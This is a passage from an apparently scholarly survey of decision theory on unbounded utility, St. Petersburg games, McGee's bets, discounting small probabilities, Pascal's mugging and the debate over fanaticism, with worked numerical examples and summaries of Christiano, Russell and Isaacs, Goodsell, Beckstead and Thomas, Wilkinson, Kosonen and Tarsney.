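In a numerical example of the proof, the baseline is worth 0, the outcomes are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, and the prospect has the probabilities in the second column.

| Result | Probability | Replace it with an even chance of | Worth of the replacement |
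|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 or 3 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 or 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 or 27 | 13.5 |

Every replacement is better than the result it replaces, so by dominance the new prospect is better than the old one. But the new prospect gives 1 with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, 3 with probability ¼ × ½ = ⅛, and so on, which leaves a probability of ½ for 0. The old prospect has the same probabilities, so the prospect is better than itself, which violates antisymmetry.

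The proof regroups only probabilities, which add up to 1 in any order, so one commenter's objection that it rearranges a divergent series doesn't apply.

An agent could escape by rejecting dominance and treating all infinitely good prospects as incomparable. Christiano finds this unsatisfying, because the agent would then be indifferent to an extra dollar in every possible world. He also argues that if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good, a contradiction follows from transitivity and the weaker assumption that a mixture is at least as good as X if all its parts are, and at most as good as X if all its parts are.

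Suppose a prospect yields 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on.

1. Pair the first result with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The first member of each pair is twice as likely as the second, so the pairs are worth (2 × 1 − 2)/3 = 0, (2 × 7 − 14)/3 = 0, and so on. The prospect is therefore at most as good as 0.
2. Now leave the 1 by itself and pair −2 with 7, −14 with 31, and so on. These pairs are worth (2 × −2 + 7)/3 = 1, (2 × −14 + 31)/3 = 1, and so on. The prospect is therefore at least as good as 1.

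To avoid the contradiction, the agent must accept that gambles worth 1 util each can combine into something worse than 1 util, or that gambles worth nothing can combine into something better than nothing. Christiano thinks that anyone who keeps unbounded utility will probably have to stop using probability to represent uncertainty.

### The sure-thing principle with infinitely many cases

Christiano's dominance assumptions extend a rule about finitely many possibilities to infinitely many. Someone might accept the finite rule and reject the infinite one. Russell and Isaacs argue in *Infinite Prospects* (2020) that this position is harder to hold than it looks.

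Their character Lin values money in proportion to its amount, without limit. She has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game, A, with prizes in dollars. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to B, an independent game of the same kind, and to add $100. The round trip costs only $50, so Lin sets out. On the doorstep she learns that ticket B has won $16. Her own game is still undecided, which makes her ticket worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home. She would have done the same whatever B had won, so in every case she ends up with the ticket she started with and $50 less than if she had stayed at home.

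Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. The principle covers any division of the possibilities into a finite or infinite list of mutually exclusive events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better given at least one event, it is better overall. Lin prefers A given any result for B and prefers B given any result for A, so the principle would require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

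For finite lists, the principle is essentially Savage's sure-thing principle. People defend that principle on the grounds that anyone who violates it can be led into a strategy sure to turn out worse than another, will sometimes pay to avoid information, and will sometimes ignore the advice of a better-informed friend who shares their values. Lin has all these faults too. The only difference is that the question she learns the answer to has infinitely many possible answers. So does the question of what is outside a window, and Russell and Isaacs consider such questions entirely normal.

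Their principle allows one outcome to be infinitely better than another, so they do not conclude that utility must be a bounded number. For example, Maggie would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for any chance, however small, of a trip to the aquarium. Two bounded numbers can represent her preferences, as long as the aquarium number always takes priority. But the principle rules out an endless sequence of prospects that are each at least twice as good as the last. If utilities are ordinary real numbers, as in the proposal to bound probability times utility, they must therefore be bounded. Since the principle allows Maggie to act on tiny chances whenever the aquarium is at stake, the argument isn't really about tiny chances.

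### McGee's bets

The philosopher Vann McGee devised a sequence of bets that are each worth taking but together guarantee a loss. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post in favour of bounded utility, sets them out in terms of an endless list of propositions. Tosses of a fair coin can play the same part:

| First heads on toss | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Bet 5 | All the bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
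| 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +80 | −80 | −1 |
| Expected utility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The third bet, for example, is worth −12 × ¼ + 32 × ⅛ = 1. After the first bet, the loss on each bet cancels the prize from the one before, and the sequence never ends. An agent that accepts every bet therefore loses 1 util no matter which toss is the first to land heads.

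The product bound doesn't prevent this. For n ≥ 2, the first n bets together win (n + 1) × 2ⁿ − 1 utils with probability 2⁻ⁿ and otherwise lose 1, so their expected value is n utils. With 20 bets, the agent has about a one-in-a-million chance of winning 22 million utils. The expected value is finite for every n. Even the complete set satisfies the bound, because it is a certain loss of 1 util.

A common limit across acts would block the sequence. If no act could have a product above B, the agent could not value the first n bets at n utils for any n greater than B. *How to co-exist with nonexistent expectations* considers agents who give some credence to a similar condition, a uniform bound on the expected utility of all possible gambles. But if the agent can have any outcome for certain, a common limit also bounds utility, because a sure outcome has probability 1 and so its product equals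 its utility. An agent whose utilities stopped at 1,000 could take six of McGee's bets but not the seventh, which has a prize of 1,024.

McGee admits that nobody can make infinitely many bets but, in a passage quoted in *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, says it would be surprising if people were rational only because they make finitely many choices. One commenter on the post compares the bets to the series −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to come to plus infinity or minus infinity depending on how the terms are grouped. Mathematicians accept that some series have no sum, rather than concluding that there is a largest whole number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Trust in Bayes*, likens McGee's argument to a puzzle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes had dismissed. Jaynes held that a problem that can't arise in finite sets can't arise in an infinite set that they approach as a well-defined limit. McGee's bets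 have no such limit, because the worth of the first n bets keeps rising while the complete set is worth −1.

I think these replies show that an agent can avoid the loss by treating all the bets as a single option, which it would refuse. But when it accepts the bets one at a time, accepting one more is always better by its own standards, and the replies don't explain when it should stop.

Another commenter on the post questions whether the agent should believe that the casino could deliver its prizes. If the universe has exactly n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and each is worth 1 util, utility is unbounded but has an expectation of 2, and a casino is very unlikely to have many planets to hand out. This doubt would soon end the sequence of bets. Suppose the agent is certain to bear its losses but may not receive its prizes. From the second bet on, bet n has an expected loss of n utils and,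 if the casino delivers, an expected gain of n + 1, so the agent should accept it only if its credence that the casino will deliver is above n/(n + 1). For the 99th bet, it would have to be over 99 per cent sure that the casino would deliver a prize of about 6 × 10³¹ utils. The casino could offer larger prizes to make up for the doubt, but this would eventually fail if the agent's credence in a prize, multiplied by the prize, stayed below some limit across all offers, a condition the product bound doesn't impose.

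### Leaving out the troublesome gambles

The usual defence of unbounded utility is to limit which prospects the agent has to rank. A commenter on Christiano's post argues that nearly all the problems attributed to unbounded utility arise only when utility is not integrable under the agent's probabilities. If an agent considers only integrable prospects, any finite mixture of them is also integrable, and so is any of them conditioned on an event of positive probability. The standard axioms for expected utility require only finite mixtures.

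An infinite mixture of prospects in the collection can fall outside it. Each prize in a St. Petersburg game is integrable when received for certain, but the game is not. Christiano's first prospect has infinite expected gains, and his second has infinite expected gains and losses. Lin's tickets are St. Petersburg games. If the agent doesn't have to rank any of these, neither Christiano nor Russell and Isaacs can derive a contradiction. McGee's bets are unaffected, since every finite set of them is integrable.

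Christiano agrees that his opponents could plausibly reject his premise that the agent has preferences over every probability distribution. He worries that they would then have no preferences about the excluded prospects, even in a thought experiment. That would give up much of the axioms' appeal, which was that they were supposed to apply to any pattern of probabilities and outcomes. Another commenter replies that people can consider a long St. Petersburg game in a thought experiment while believing that such games are less likely than their short descriptions suggest.

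Christiano also says that his own beliefs aren't integrable. His expectation for the number of happy people seems to diverge, as in the St. Petersburg game. A leverage penalty wouldn't help, because it applies to how many people a single decision affects, not to the size of the universe. If 3↑↑↑3 people could depend on one decision, there could also be 3↑↑↑3 people making similar decisions about sandwiches. Someone with these beliefs can't exclude divergent prospects without excluding their own situation.

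In *Unbounded Utility*, Goodsell (2023) criticises an older version of the restriction. Jeffrey dismissed the St. Petersburg game by saying that anyone who offers it is lying about the size of their bank. Goodsell replies that the player need not be certain of payment. If the chance that the bank honours a prize of 2ⁿ utils is 1/n, the expected utility is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is still infinite. He also compares the number of happy lives to the total mass of gold in the universe. Physics might show that the expected mass of gold is finite, but it would be optimistic to infer this from a theory of decision.

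So the restriction works for people whose beliefs already satisfy it. To work for anyone else, it would have to give them a reason to change their beliefs, for example by assigning zero credence to divergent gambles.

### Unbounded utility without the countable principle

Goodsell's own theory keeps all the prospects and unbounded utility, and rejects the Countable Sure-Thing Principle. He illustrates the conflict with two St. Petersburg games that use the same sequence of coin tosses, except that the second game ignores the first toss. The games have the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they should be equally good. But suppose the second game is settled n tosses after the first toss. It then pays 2ⁿ utils, while the first game has an even chance of paying 2 or 2ⁿ⁺¹, so the first game is worth 2ⁿ + 1. The first game is better for every n, so by the countable principle it is better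 overall.

Without that principle, Goodsell proves that the following assumptions are consistent:

- The agent ranks all prospects, including every possible assignment of outcomes to coin tosses.
- Savage's finite sure-thing principle holds.
- Utility is unbounded in both directions.
- Moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones always improves a prospect. This is *stochastic dominance*.

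His proof begins by capping each prospect's gains at t utils and its losses at −t, so that its expected utility is finite. One prospect ranks at least as high as another if its capped expected utility is at least as high for every t beyond some point. This ranking satisfies the finite sure-thing principle and stochastic dominance, but it leaves some pairs unranked because which prospect has the higher capped expected utility can keep changing as t grows. He ranks the remaining pairs with a further construction.

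This theory doesn't require the product bound. The St. Petersburg game violates the bound but still ranks above every sure prize and below the Petrograd game, where every prize is 1 util higher.

But Goodsell's assumptions imply expected utility theory only for prospects with finitely many outcomes. For example, a game that pays n utils if the first heads comes on toss n satisfies the product bound and has an expected utility of 2. Any cap lowers that expected utility below 2, so the capped ranking puts the game below a sure 2 utils. Other rankings that satisfy the same assumptions rank the two equally. Goodsell thinks people should be suspicious of expected utility theory in infinite cases, because the most natural argument for it relies on the principle he rejects. An agent that follows his theory would still make Lin's pointless journey.

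*Decision theory unbound* (2024), a later journal article, discusses the theory. In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell adds the assumption that multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves rankings unchanged, and proves that this is consistent with the rest. Unbounded utility therefore doesn't contradict itself, but its supporters still have to decide whether to accept Lin's losses.

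### What bounded utility costs

Bounding utility avoids all these contradictions. Christiano calls it by far the easiest way out, but adds that bounded utility is a claim about what people prefer, so it isn't clear that they can simply adopt it. In a comment on his post, he quotes an earlier reply to McGee that "the utility function is not up for grabs."

Goodsell's main objection is that bounded utility can favour giving someone a chocolate bar over saving many lives. Suppose n happy lives bring utility very close to its limit. There is an even chance that the world contains either one person, who is happy, or 100n people, 99n of whom will die painlessly as babies. An agent can either give the one person a chocolate bar if that person is alone, or save the 99n people if they exist. If n is large enough, the agent must choose the chocolate bar.

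Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 1 util, the limit is 10¹⁵ utils, and every 8 billion happy lives close half of the remaining gap between total utility and the limit. The first life is then worth about 87,000 chocolate bars. After 400 billion lives, the gap is 10¹⁵/2⁵⁰, or about 0.9 utils, so no number of further lives could be worth as much as one bar. If utility approached the limit more slowly, it would still reach this point, but after more lives.

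An agent with bounded utility can still always prefer more happy lives to fewer when both are certain and nothing else is at stake, because its utility can keep rising without passing the bound. The problem appears when the agent has to weigh extra lives against other goods or take risks to get them. Beckstead and Thomas point out that avoiding recklessness tends to require implausibly extreme risk aversion. They also point out that events in distant places and times can affect which action is best even if the agent can't influence them, which is the basis of the Egyptology objection. They add that even an agent with bounded utility will accept some counterintuitive long shots.

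McGee makes a similar complaint about a single life. If the value of future happiness is bounded, there must be some time so distant that the agent would give up a thousand years of bliss starting then for a Snickers bar today. Russell and Isaacs quote this objection and find such preferences weird. They also quote the case of a Methuselah who would give up a dollar for any chance above zero of extending his life, provided the extension is long enough. His preferences seem fine to them, although they lead to the same trouble as Lin's. After making the case for the countable principle, Russell and Isaacs say they are not sure what to think.

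*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* describes bounded utility as natural. When its author tries to imagine a perfect world, each improvement seems to matter less than the one before, as though the world were approaching an optimum. The commenter who compared McGee's bets to a series with no sum objects that an agent near its maximum would care less and less about anything new. Neither impression settles whether utility should be bounded, since people have little experience judging worlds like these.

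### Where the limit should be

The same commenter argues that a bound low enough to matter in practice seems to make the agent insensitive to the number of people at stake, while a bound as high as numbers like 3↑↑↑3 makes no practical difference.

Whether a bound on utility protects Pascal from Bostrom's mugger depends on how high the bound is. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10⁻¹⁶, and he values his wallet at one happy day. If his utility cannot exceed B happy days, the mugger's best offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × B, so Pascal is safe only if B is at most 10¹⁶, or about 340 billion happy lives of 80 years. If he thought the mugger had a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of being honest, B would have to be at most 10¹⁰, or about 340,000 such lives. A bound set for one mugger may therefore fail against a more credible one, and lowering it to stop both makes the chocolate bar problem arise sooner.

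A bound on probability times utility has the same weakness, since a bound of 100 utils still lets the mugger take the wallet. A bound on utility alone depends only on the agent's preferences, so new evidence can't raise it, but the agent has to justify why value stops increasing there and not at ten times the amount. The bound on the product follows from everything the agent believes and values, so it needs no separate justification, but it can rise when the evidence changes.

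The implications of a limit on utility are also easier to work out. If the limit is B, no prize can justify giving up a guaranteed util for a chance smaller than 1/B of winning it. Pascal could try to find his B by asking how small a chance of the best imaginable future would still be worth giving up his wallet for. To find his limit on probability times utility, he would need to add up his expected gains and losses over every possibility, including those he hasn't thought of yet.

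## The case for ignoring small probabilities and the case for accepting fanaticism

Pascal could avoid that calculation by looking only at probabilities. If the chance that the mugger will deliver is small enough, he treats it as zero and keeps his wallet, however much the mugger promises. Some philosophers recommend this. Others have examined the drawbacks of avoiding fanaticism, whether by ignoring small probabilities or by bounding utility, and think that accepting fanaticism may be less bad.

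### Rounding small probabilities down to zero

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed that very small probabilities should be "neglected and assumed to be zero". D'Alembert and Buffon took up the idea later in the century, according to the forum post *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that’s a good thing*. Monton revived it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), arguing that people who maximise expected utility in the St. Petersburg game or in Pascal's alley will, with high probability, needlessly end up poor and near death.

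In the simplest version of the rule, as Kosonen states it, the agent conditionalises on the very improbable outcomes not happening and then maximises expected utility. Suppose Pascal ignores anything less probable than one in a million. His credence in the mugger's promise is 10⁻¹⁶, so he treats paying as a loss of 1 util, however large a reward the mugger promises. He can still learn from evidence, because he ignores small probabilities only when he chooses. If the Seine turned to wine, his credence in the mugger's powers could rise above one in a million, and he would then take the offer seriously.

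This rule stops the finite offers that the product bound lets through. Nicholas Smith's version does not, because its threshold drops low enough to keep every outcome of a finite gamble. Like the product bound, his version solves the problem of the endless game but does not stop the mugger's offer.

### How the outcomes are divided

A fixed threshold has a more basic problem. Suppose Anna can buy a raffle ticket with a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning a prize worth 1,000,000 utils. The organisers will put the prize in an envelope of one of 100 colours, chosen at random. Anna doesn't care about the colour, and her threshold for ignoring probabilities is one in a million.

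| How Anna describes winning | Probability of each outcome | Worth of the ticket after discounting | Total probability times utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome: she wins | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 outcomes: she wins with a particular colour | 1 in 10,000,000 | 0 | 10 |

If the ticket costs 1 util, she should buy it on the first description and refuse it on the second. Almost any good can be divided like this. Beckstead and Thomas ask whether "ten years of happy life" is a single payoff or many slightly different lives, each very improbable. If the number of years could be any real number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, every exact length has probability zero, and the agent would have to ignore them all.

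The product bound avoids this problem because it covers all events, and the value of an event is the sum of the values of its parts. Winning contributes 10 utils however Anna divides it. Applying the threshold to all events would not help her in the same way, since winning is above the threshold and every way of winning is below it, and she can't count winning while ignoring every way it could happen.

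Beckstead and Thomas offer a repair called *tail discounting*, which ranks payoffs from worst to best. A payoff is extreme if the probability of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below a threshold ε. The agent compares prospects by their expected value conditional on the payoff not being extreme, and uses extreme payoffs only to break ties. In effect, the agent cuts the best ε and the worst ε of probability from each prospect, even if that removes only part of a payoff's probability. Anna's ticket then loses a tenth of its chance of winning and is worth about 9 utils, whether or not she distinguishes the colours.

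The choice of threshold still seems arbitrary. If ε is 0.00001 and value has no upper limit, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some greater one, which will hardly satisfy people who object to fanaticism. The results are even stranger close to the threshold. Suppose the chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives with one option is one trillionth of a per cent below ε, and the chance of creating a single life with another is two trillionths of a per cent higher than that. Under tail discounting, the first option is no better than the second. Beckstead and Thomas note that a vague threshold might soften the problem, but they don't pursue the idea.

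### Paying to avoid one's own choices

An agent that ignores improbable events may disagree with its later self, because those events matter a great deal if they happen. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, imagines two options that differ only in one very improbable event, where the second is better. An agent that neglects the event ranks the options equally. But it would prefer the second if it learned that the event had happened, and would be indifferent if it learned that it hadn't. This violates the sure-thing principle. A tie-breaker gives the right answer here, but not if the first option is a penny better in every other case.

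Barrington (2022) adds in *Deontological decision theory* that excluding a possibility changes the value of every act it is relevant to. An agent that gives a possibility zero weight will not bet on it at any odds.

Kosonen observes that the alternatives to fanaticism are also vulnerable to money pumps. It is easy to build one for an agent with a threshold of one in a million:

1. A seller is about to draw a ball, which has a 1-in-100 chance of being red. If it is red, the seller will offer the agent a ticket for 1,000 utils. The ticket has a 1-in-100,000 chance of winning a billion utils.
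2. After a red ball, the chance of winning is above the threshold and the ticket is worth 10,000 utils, so the agent will buy it.
3. Before the draw, the chance of a red ball followed by a win is one in ten million, so the agent ignores it. The agent foresees only a 1-in-100 chance of wasting 1,000 utils, which is an expected loss of 10.
4. The agent therefore pays the seller 5 utils to withdraw the offer.

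The agent could have had the same result without paying by turning down the ticket. An expected utility maximiser would value the coming offer at 100 − 10 = 90 utils and would not pay to avoid it.

### Discounting by knowledge and by evidence

Kosonen also describes *knowledge-based discounting*, a rule with no numerical threshold. The agent conditionalises on everything it knows and then maximises expected utility. If Pascal knows that the man in the alley has no magic powers, he gives the promise no weight. How outcomes are divided makes no difference, because Pascal's knowledge rules out every way the man might have kept his promise.

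It is hard to say when Pascal knows this. If someone knows that the first ticket in a fair raffle with ten million tickets will lose, they seem to know the same about each of the others, yet one of them will win. If the odds alone never let anyone know that an unlikely outcome won't happen, then gambles with stated odds still count in full. Kosonen's charity, which has a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷ lives, would then still be a better choice than saving one person for certain.

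Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* appeals instead to the quality of the evidence. Evidence is typically too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome, and this sometimes gives an agent good reason to treat the probability as zero. The argument applies better to muggers than to raffles, because Pascal has no evidence to settle whether the mugger's chance of being honest is 10⁻¹⁶ or 10⁻²⁰, whereas anyone can calculate the probability of 87 heads in a row. But a probability can be indeterminate without being small enough to ignore. If Pascal's evidence is too coarse to exclude zero, it may also be too coarse to exclude 10⁻¹², and at that probability a promise of 10¹⁸ utils has an expected value of a million utils.

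The product bound justifies ignoring some small probabilities, since it guarantees that sufficiently improbable events contribute little to expected utility. An agent can safely leave out such an event to save effort, provided the total probability of everything it leaves out is also small. Anna could drop one colour of envelope but not all 100. Leaving events out only approximates expected utility, so it can't protect Pascal, whose remote chance is worth 100 utils, which is too much to leave out.

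Tail discounting gives the St. Petersburg game a finite value without the product bound. With a threshold of one in a million, it cuts off nearly all the prizes above 2²⁰ utils, and the game is worth about 20 utils. An opponent of fanaticism can therefore use the same rule to give such games finite values and to reject the mugger's offer.

### The chain of trades

To avoid fanaticism, an agent must at some point refuse the devil in Beckstead and Thomas's example, who keeps offering ten times as many years of life for a 0.1 per cent cut in probability. Their general argument, which doesn't assume expected utility theory, begins with the idea of a *timid* agent. However we define a slight decrease in probability, there is some prize for which a timid agent will refuse such a decrease, no matter how much larger the new prize is.

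1. Take any sure good and any target probability, however small.
2. If the agent isn't timid, there is some standard of slightness by which it always accepts a slight decrease in probability in return for a large enough prize.
3. A finite number of slight decreases leads from certainty to the target. If each decrease is 0.1 per cent, it takes 23,015 trades to get below one in ten billion.
4. The agent prefers each prospect to the one before. If its preferences are transitive, it prefers the last to the first, which is fanaticism.

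So every theory must be timid, fanatical or intransitive. Someone who gives up transitivity can prefer each of the devil's tickets to the previous one without preferring the last to the first. Beckstead and Thomas leave that possibility to other writers and concentrate on the drawbacks of timidity and fanaticism. The product bound doesn't affect the argument, because every ticket has a finite expected value.

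Wilkinson argues that there is no good place to stop the chain. According to an online *Summary* of the argument, rejecting fanaticism means that for some sure value v and some small probability ε, no prize at probability ε is better than v. Suppose that some prize at ε is better than a smaller sure value. If multiplying both by the same number never changed their ranking, scaling the sure value up to v would give a prize at ε that is better than v. An agent that rejects fanaticism must therefore let its ranking change when everything at stake grows in the same proportion, which violates a principle called Scale Independence.

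The agent could keep Scale Independence by holding that no prize at probability ε is better than even a trivial sure value. But if probabilities descend from 1 to ε in tiny steps, there must then be two adjacent probabilities such that no value at the lower one is better than even a trivial value at the higher one. Curing one headache at the higher probability would be at least as good as saving everyone alive at the very slightly lower one.

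The forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* attributes much of the resistance to fanaticism to psychological biases such as scope neglect, the tendency to respond to large numbers as if they were similar in size. Beckstead and Thomas also allow that intuition may be unreliable about payoffs too large to comprehend. That explanation works less well for resistance to timidity, since each of the devil's trades looks attractive even to people who can't picture the prize.

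### Ancient Egypt and distant galaxies

The Egyptology objection began as a complaint about the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average well-being. On that view, whether a couple should have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects the average. It seems absurd that research in Egyptology should bear on the couple's decision.

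Bounded utility can have similar results. Suppose the utility of a world containing n happy lives is n/(n + 100), which approaches 1 as n grows but never reaches it. An agent must choose between adding ten happy lives for certain and a 5 per cent chance of adding 1,000.

| Happy lives in ancient Egypt | Expected gain from ten sure lives | Expected gain from the 5 per cent chance | Better choice |
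|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 0.045 | Ten sure lives |
| 10,000 | 0.0000098 | 0.0000446 | The 5 per cent chance |

The agent can't affect ancient Egypt, but its choice depends on how many people flourished there. Tail discounting avoids this particular result if value is proportional to the number of lives, because adding the same number of lives to every outcome doesn't change which outcomes are extreme.

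Uncertainty about distant places is also a problem for discounting small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas first made this point with an example about people in another galaxy. Russell gives a simpler proof that uses only stochastic dominance, the principle that moving probability from worse outcomes to better ones improves a prospect.

Suppose an agent on Earth can create one happy life for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of creating eleven. A galaxy the agent cannot affect has a 10 per cent chance of being empty and a 9 per cent chance of containing each number of happy lives from one to ten. The gamble succeeds exactly when the galaxy is empty.

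| Total happy lives | Probability with the sure life | Probability with the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| Each number from 2 to 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 11 | 9% | 10% |

Choosing the long shot moves one percentage point of probability from a total of one life to a total of eleven and changes nothing else, so it is better by stochastic dominance. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant to choices on Earth, the long shot must also be better on its own. The same construction works at any odds. For a chance of one in a quadrillion, it uses a quadrillion possible nonzero populations for the galaxy and a prize of a quadrillion and one lives. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance and treats distant uncertainty as irrelevant must therefore accept fanaticism.

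Wilkinson's version concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than about Egypt. Uncertainty about the valley is independent of the agent's gamble, but it is wide enough to make the long shot dominate the sure thing. An agent who rejects fanaticism and thinks that known facts about the valley are irrelevant knows that, after years of research, it would no longer think the long shot better, whatever it learned. Wilkinson finds it more absurd to ignore a judgement that one is certain to reach than to accept fanaticism.

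### Russell's objections, and what the product bound adds

Russell finds neither argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them conflict with fanaticism once gambles can have infinitely many outcomes.

The galaxy argument relies on *separability*, the principle that if one option is better than another, it stays better when the same distant prospect accompanies both. Let W be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. Another coin toss determines the outcomes of two more games, X and Y. On heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, these outcomes are swapped. Taken alone, X and Y each create 1, 3, 7, … lives with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so W is better than either. By separability, two copies of W, one here and one far away, must be better than X here and Y far away. But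 X and Y together always create exactly twice as many lives as W.

The Indus Valley argument relies on a principle that Russell calls *Negative Reflection*. It holds that if A is not better than B whatever the answer to some question, then A is not better than B. Kosonen illustrates how this principle can conflict with dominance, using a St. Petersburg game improved to create one extra life whatever happens. The improved game dominates the ordinary one because of the extra life. Yet given any particular result of the improved game, a fanatic would rather play the ordinary game than keep that result, so Negative Reflection implies that the improved game is not better.

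Kosonen turns the same pair of games into a money pump, in which a fanatic loses $50 for nothing, as Lin did on her pointless journey. The fanatic knows that it would later pay $100 to make an exchange, so it pays $50 beforehand to rule that exchange out.

The product bound gives a fanatic a way to answer all of this. Suppose an agent ranks prospects by their expected number of happy lives, and considers only prospects for which that expectation is finite. Stochastic dominance, separability and Negative Reflection then all hold together with fanaticism:

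- A distant prospect adds the same finite amount to the expected value of each option, so it can't change their order.
- The expected value of an option is the average of its expected values given each answer to a question, so an option that is no better given any answer can't be better overall.
- Fanaticism concerns prospects with at most two outcomes, whose expectations are always finite.

The agent never faces the games that Russell and Kosonen use. An ordinary fanatic who satisfies the product bound is therefore more consistent than one who doesn't.

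The arguments *for* fanaticism gain less. Russell considers restricting separability to prospects with finitely many outcomes, which would be enough for the galaxy argument, and asks what could motivate the restricted principle without motivating the general one. The same question applies to a restriction to finite expectations, because the idea that distant lives are irrelevant doesn't depend on whether their expected number is finite. Russell also thinks people should take infinite cases seriously, since there are infinitely many live possibilities for what the universe is like.

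Kosonen reports another restriction of separability, due to Wilkinson, under which uncertainty about distant lives is irrelevant only if it is independent of the agent's own options. W, X and Y depend on the same coin tosses, so the restricted principle doesn't apply to them. The restricted principle is consistent with stochastic dominance and still leads to fanaticism. One reason to accept it is to keep as much of separability as possible, though it is not obvious why correlation should make distant lives relevant.

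The bound also leaves a fanatic exposed to infinite payoffs, unless the fanatic gives them zero credence. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic who thinks an infinite payoff better than any finite one must prefer any chance of it, however small, to any finite good. Some finite prize at the same probability is better than the finite good, and the infinite payoff is better than that prize. The fanatic would therefore keep pursuing an infinite payoff despite any evidence short of proof that it was impossible, whereas its interest in finite prizes depends on the odds.

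### The price of each way out

Avoiding fanaticism creates its own problems, which Russell illustrates with a utility function of −2⁻ⁿ for n happy lives. The function never rises above zero, so it isn't fanatical about gains. It also escapes the Egyptology objection, because adding m lives to every outcome multiplies every expected utility by 2⁻ᵐ and leaves their order unchanged. But if negative values of n stand for unhappy lives, utility falls without limit as their number grows. Fifty unhappy lives have a utility of about −1.1 × 10¹⁵. Starting from zero lives, the agent would accept one unhappy life for certain to avoid a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of fifty.

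Russell proves more generally that anyone who accepts stochastic dominance, the sure-thing principle and the irrelevance of known distant facts must be fanatical about gains or about losses. The result also requires that changes in one place can always compensate for changes in another, and that a fair gamble between a good and a bad outcome is always good, bad or neutral.

| Position | What it can keep | What it gives up |
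|---|---|---|
| Separate bounded utilities for near and distant places, added together | Separability and Negative Reflection | Compensation: a galaxy can become so full of value that more lives there can't make up for losses elsewhere |
| Bounded utility of the combined total | Negative Reflection and compensation | The irrelevance of distant places, even when the facts about them are known |
| Discounting small probabilities | Refusal of very improbable prizes | The sure-thing principle |
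| Fanaticism over all prospects | The sure-thing principle, and separability for finite gambles | Negative Reflection and general separability |

Russell finds all of these positions strange and thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them. Kosonen (2025) also calls the debate inconclusive.

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuition against fanaticism can't be fully satisfied because it conflicts with three very weak principles: preferences should not be circular, a certain outcome is preferable to a worse certain outcome, and for any outcome, both a better and a worse one are possible. The conflict arises when the intuition covers small changes in probability as well as choices between a sure thing and a long shot.

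Suppose there are a million equally likely states, each with 10 million happy lives. A trade adds one life in every state but removes 2 million from one of them. An agent that never lets a one-in-a-million loss outweigh a sure gain of one life will accept this trade, and then the same trade for each of the other states. After a million trades, every state has gained a million lives and lost 2 million, so the agent has exchanged a certain 10 million lives for a certain 9 million. Since it prefers the 10 million, its preferences are circular. Bounded utility and tail discounting avoid circular preferences, so an agent that follows either must at some point refuse the sure gain because of a one-in-a-million loss. The product bound doesn't resolve the problem, since every prospect here has finitely many outcomes.

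*Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (Tarsney 2026) revisits the arguments for and against both sides in moral decisions. Tarsney recommends a position in between, which permits preferences that are neither fanatical nor opposed to fanaticism, because the agent need not rank every long shot against every sure thing. In an earlier version of this approach, which Russell and Kosonen both discuss, stochastic dominance is the only requirement on preferences. Pascal could then reasonably keep his wallet or hand it over, as long as neither choice dominated the other. He would lose that freedom if he were uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the universe contained, because the option with higher expected utility would then dominate the other. This happens less readily when the advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous prize.
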